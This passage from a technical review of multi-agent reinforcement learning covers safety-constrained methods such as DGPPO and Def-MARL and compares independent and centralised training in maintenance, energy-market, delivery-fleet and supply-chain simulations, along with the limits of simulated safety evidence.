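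DGPPO learns a barrier function that each agent applies to what it senses nearby. The team is safe when every agent's value is zero or below. The safety proof holds for teams of any size, provided every agent meets the barrier condition.

During training, DGPPO improves task performance where the condition holds and reduces violations where it does not. It counts safe states as zero before averaging violations, so they cannot offset unsafe ones. If nine states meet the condition with 0.1 to spare and one breaks it by 0.9, the average is 0.09. Without this step, the average would be zero, and a limit on it would not detect the violation.

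In simulations with three engines, all using the same settings, Zhang and colleagues report safety rates close to 100% and task performance that matched that of methods with no safety constraint. The learned barrier function is an approximation, so the proof does not guarantee that these policies are safe.

The group's other method, Def-MARL, avoids the unstable multiplier by introducing a target $z$ for the task cost, which measures how poorly the agents do the task. If $J(\pi)$ is the task cost of a policy and $h(\pi)$ its worst violation, the method looks for the smallest $z$ for which

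$$\min_\pi\; \max\big\{h(\pi),\ J(\pi) - z\big\} \;\le\; 0.$$

Suppose a safe route has a task cost of 10 and a worst violation of −1, while a shortcut has a task cost of 6 and a worst violation of 2. With a target of 6, the maximum is 4 for the safe route and 2 for the shortcut, so neither meets the condition. The safe route meets it once the target rises to 10, but the shortcut never does, however high the target. Because the formula subtracts the target $z$ instead of multiplying by it, a large target does not make policy updates larger.

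The agents train together on different targets. After training, they look for the smallest safe target using local estimates of the worst future violation, and they may exchange messages.

Across eight simulated tasks, Def-MARL was as safe as the most cautious methods tested and performed as well as those that sacrificed safety. Zhang and colleagues also flew small drones on two cooperative tasks, including keeping a moving target in view. Def-MARL completed every trial without a safety violation. Model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead, sometimes got stuck or behaved unsafely.

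The theory behind DGPPO and Def-MARL assumes that the same state and joint action always lead to the same next state. A gust of wind would break this assumption, and if disturbances are large enough, there may be no policy that can rule out safety violations.

| Method | Shared in training | Shared in use | Meaning of "safe" | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDiSTL | Team state, simulator and policy network | Teammates' positions or messages, depending on the task | Worst violation per episode is within a limit on average | Measurement |
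| Price exchange | One policy for each type of agent | One number, sent to neighbours | Average total use is within a limit | Proof for agents that do not affect one another's states, and measurement |
| Coordination graph | All positions and data from every pair | Pair observations and messages | Average collisions are within a limit | Proof about value estimates, and measurement |
| SS-MARL | Whole-team critics and, in the best version, one policy | Messages from nearby agents | Each agent's average cost is within its limit | Measurement, with a flawed proof |
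| Co2PO | Central critics and team cost | Occasional warnings | Average team cost is within a limit by the end of training | Measurement |
| Shield | Model or rules, built in advance | Whatever the shield needs to check | No violations in training or use | Proof, if the model or rules are correct |
| DGPPO | Task cost, barrier function and policy | Observations of nearby agents | No violations in use | Proof for an exact barrier function, and measurement |
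| Def-MARL | Joint training on many targets | Local observations and messages | No violations in use | Proof for the exact problem, and measurement, including real drones |

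## Simulations of infrastructure, supply chains and energy markets

The choice between independent and centralised training depends partly on who owns the agents. The owner of a delivery fleet can pool its vehicles' data and reward them all for the fleet's results, but competing power companies keep their data private and each seeks its own profit. Researchers have simulated both situations, and they usually account for failures by subtracting a penalty from the reward instead of setting a separate safety limit.

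### Maintaining equipment with backups

Most comparisons of IPPO and MAPPO show only which method did better. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each fell short of the best possible result, using systems small enough for a planning program to solve almost optimally.

Each system has four components, with one agent per component. A component is undamaged, badly damaged or failed, and it deteriorates at random until its agent repairs it. At each step, the agent can do nothing, inspect or repair. Inspections are sometimes wrong, so the agent acts on an estimate of its component's condition. All four agents share one cost, which covers repairs (30 to 90 each), inspections (3 to 8), a fee of 4 for mobilising a crew, and 750 times the probability that the whole system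 fails.

The systems differ in how many of their four components must work. A series system needs all four, a parallel system needs only one, with the other three as backups, and two intermediate systems need two or three.

The reference is SARSOP, a planner that is given the deterioration probabilities and the estimates for all four components. In the parallel system, its policy cost 50.4 and its lower bound on the optimal cost was 43.7, so the optimal cost could be up to 13% lower. However, two central learners trained without using the planner ended within 1% of its policy's cost, which suggests that little improvement is possible.

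The table shows how much more each method cost than the planner, using the best of ten training runs. The third column is for agents that choose their actions separately but see every component's estimate.

| Components that must work | Central learner | Separate policies, full information | MAPPO | IPPO | Best fixed maintenance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 (series) | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 22% |
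| 3 of 4 | 2.9% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 18% |
| 2 of 4 | 2.2% | 4.2% | 6.8% | 5.3% | 15% |
| 1 of 4 (parallel) | 0.8% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 8.6% | 39% |

Bhustali and colleagues report that the average loss from decentralisation rises from 0.3% in the series system to 10.3% in the parallel one. That average covers seven methods with very different amounts of shared information, so it does not measure the loss from independent training. IPPO and MAPPO stayed within 1.5 percentage points of each other on every system, and IPPO did better when two components had to work.

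In the parallel system, agents with full information still had costs 6.8% higher than the planner's, so missing information explains little of the loss. Separate policies with full information and a shared cost can in principle match a central policy, but training did not find the best policies. In their best run, the agents maintained only component 2, while the planner maintained components 1 and 2.

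A one-step game, adapted from one that Bhustali and colleagues analyse, shows why backups make coordination harder. Two components have failed, repairs cost 50 and 30, and a system failure costs 200. If the other agent repairs with probability $q$, the benefit of a repair that costs $c$ is

$$\text{series: } 200q - c, \qquad\qquad \text{parallel: } 200(1-q) - c.$$

In the series system, each agent gains more from repairing when the other repairs more often. Unless both start out repairing very rarely, they push each other towards the best outcome, in which both repair. In the parallel system, each agent gains less from repairing when the other repairs more often. The agents can settle on making only the cheaper repair or only the more expensive one. If they settle on the more expensive one, neither agent can improve the outcome by changing only its own action.

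The agents in these results share networks as well as costs, so the results do not show how separately trained agents would perform. The loss in larger systems is also unknown, because no planner can provide a reference for them. Total cost combines maintenance spending with the risk of failure, so a policy with a lower total cost is not necessarily safer. When Bhustali and colleagues broke down the excess costs, they found that some policies repaired too often, while others left a higher risk of failure.

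### Markets of rival firms

When agents represent competing firms, local reward is part of what researchers want to study. *EU-ETS under attack?* (Gonzalez-Ruiz, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues, 2026) used IPPO to examine an Italian proposal to remove the carbon price from the bids of certain gas power plants. In the model, sixteen generation companies decide which plants and batteries to build or close between 2025 and 2040. Each company sees public market data and its own portfolio, and its reward is its own profit. A policymaker agent sets targets for renewable energy and storage auctions to reduce the system's costs and emissions.

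Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues gave every agent its own policy and critic, with no shared networks, because real competitors do not share information. This design also scales better, since a central critic needs much more memory as the number of agents grows.

The study tested whether the choice of algorithm mattered by training IPPO and MAPPO three times each, with and without the proposal, under one of its four market designs. The two methods led to similar costs and emissions, though the study doesn't report the size of the difference. Both supported the main conclusion that the proposal lowers costs slightly but raises emissions substantially. In the main IPPO runs for that market design, costs fell by 9% and emissions rose by 25%. The mix of technologies differed more between the methods, with offshore wind under MAPPO replacing some of the solar power built under IPPO. The conclusion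 about emissions is therefore more reliable than any forecast of what companies will build.

A higher total reward would not make one method better here, because the companies' extra profit might come from consumers. It matters more whether any company could still gain by changing its policy alone. Researchers could test this by freezing fifteen companies' policies and retraining the remaining one. Agreement between IPPO and MAPPO is weaker evidence of an equilibrium, because both use the same kind of policy update and could stop at the same poor outcome.

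*Assessing Long-Term Electricity Market Design for Ambitious Decarbonization Targets* (Gonzalez-Ruiz, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues, 2025) describes an extensive search for training settings that made an earlier version of the model produce outcomes consistent with competition. The search makes the model more useful for comparing policies, but the competitive outcomes are partly a product of it, so they cannot show that independent learners naturally compete.

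Central critics made a larger difference in a smaller market. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Low-Carbon P2P Energy Trading among Self-Interested Microgrids* (2026) simulates four local electricity networks that trade with one another. An independent PPO method improved quickly but then got stuck at a local optimum about $20 an hour below the study's own version of MAPPO. Another MAPPO version also did much worse, which the study attributes to its critic's limited capacity, so centralising the critic was not enough by itself. With the same learning method, average daily losses also depended on the rule for matching buyers and sellers, ranging from $124 under the best rule to $221 under the worst.

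### One owner with many agents

A single owner can choose both the rewards and the training method. In Vales-Alonso and Alcaraz (2026), *Emergent Charging Coordination in Electric Delivery Fleets*, every van uses the same policy to decide at each delivery stop whether, where and how much to charge. The policy's inputs are the van's battery level, its remaining time and the number of busy connectors at nearby stations. A shift succeeds if the van finishes its route on time without its battery falling below 10%.

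Vales-Alonso and Alcaraz trained one van at a time while the others ran frozen copies of earlier policies. The learning van's reward depended only on its own route, and afterwards every van received the new policy. Independent PPO with a shared policy did not train, and MAPPO did not match this method either, though they tried it with several ways of assigning rewards and a range of settings.

Freezing the other vans removes non-stationarity during each episode. The vans also make decisions at different moments, so consecutive records usually belong to different vans, and an advantage estimate that compares each record with the next is meaningless. Following one van fixes this as well. Even with these changes, PPO had to start by imitating a simple charging rule, because random exploration did worse than never charging. The failure of independent PPO is therefore evidence about this way of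 collecting data and rewarding whole shifts, and does not show that independent learning fails in fleets generally.

In simulations of twenty cities, sixteen of which were not used in training, the best policy completed 98.6% of shifts. A planner given each shift's future in advance completed 99.5%, and a rule that sent vans with low batteries to the nearest station completed 73%. Local reward may have worked well because what helps one van usually helps the others. A van that avoids a busy station saves time and leaves a connector free.

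Interests can also diverge within one business. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (Lejmi, 2026) divides an automated trading desk into two independent learners, one that quotes prices and one that manages the risk of the assets the desk accumulates. The division alone performed poorly, but results improved when the rewards included part of the desk's total result and penalized the quoting agent for adverse price movements after its trades. This resembles giving each robot in the helping game a share of its partner's reward. The evidence is limited because each version was trained only once and none established a positive average portfolio value.

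### Shared and separate profits in a supply chain

The earlier study *An Analysis of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Inventory Control Systems* (Mousa, van de Berg and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of local reward more directly. It simulated supply chains in which each agent runs one site, such as a factory or shop. The agent sees its own stock, unfilled orders and incoming deliveries, and decides how much to order. In the main tests, every agent's reward was the average profit of all the sites.

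| Method | Reward, four-stage chain | Reward, branching chain |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that knows future demand | 619 | 926 |
| Central learner | 477 | 716 |
| MAPPO | 463 | 651 |
| IPPO, separate networks | 444 | 642 |
| IPPO, shared networks | 439 | 563 |
| Distributed planning without learning | 417 | 754 |

IPPO with separate networks earned 4% less reward than MAPPO in the four-stage chain and 1% less in the branching one. Sharing a network across agents reduced IPPO's reward in the branching chain, probably because a site that supplies two others needs a different policy from one that supplies a single customer. In an eight-stage chain, MAPPO outperformed the central learner, though Mousa and colleagues note that retuning the central learner might have changed this result.

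They then rewarded each agent for its own site's profit, a comparison the benchmark studies did not make. Training became unstable and total profit fell. IPPO with separate networks lost the most and IPPO with shared networks the least. MAPPO's profit also fell considerably, especially in the four-stage chain, so its central critic did not make up for the change in reward. As in the helping game, the incentives may be the cause. A site pays for the extra stock it holds, but some of the benefit goes to sites further down the chain.

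Training independent businesses' policies on shared profit assumes an agreement between them that may not exist. The businesses could let a trusted organisation train the policies in a simulator, but each would still have an incentive to change its policy afterwards if that raised its own profit.

### Safety outside the simulator

Accidents during training in a simulator harm nobody. For these applications, guaranteeing safety at every update is therefore less important than ensuring that the finished policy stays safe when real conditions differ from simulated ones.

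Mousa and colleagues trained agents with fixed delivery times and then tested them with random delays. IPPO and MAPPO lost much more reward than the central learner. The IPPO and MAPPO agents observe when incoming shipments are due, but those dates are only forecasts once deliveries can be late. Training with random delays almost closed the gap, but this requires the designer to anticipate the disruption.

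Some hazards cannot appear in a simulation because the model leaves them out:

- In the maintenance study, components deteriorate independently. If each of four backups has a 10% chance of failing, all four fail together once in 10,000 cases. A flood that disables all four with a probability of 1% makes a total failure about 100 times as likely.
- In the delivery study, the vans' predictions of travel times match the simulated times exactly, so no van runs low because traffic was worse than predicted. Vales-Alonso and Alcaraz also kept only test scenarios in which the planner could complete at least 99% of shifts. Their reward treats a nearly empty battery much like a late finish.
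- The carbon-market model has no limits on transmission lines, so the companies' investments cannot overload one.

The maintenance, carbon-market, delivery and inventory studies and the power-system benchmark all report simulations, and none provides safety records from real operation. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one shift in 10,000 ends in a serious failure, a fleet would need about 30,000 shifts without such a failure. With 45 vans each working one shift a day, that would take 667 days for each training method, and longer if bad weather or a power cut can affect many vans at once.
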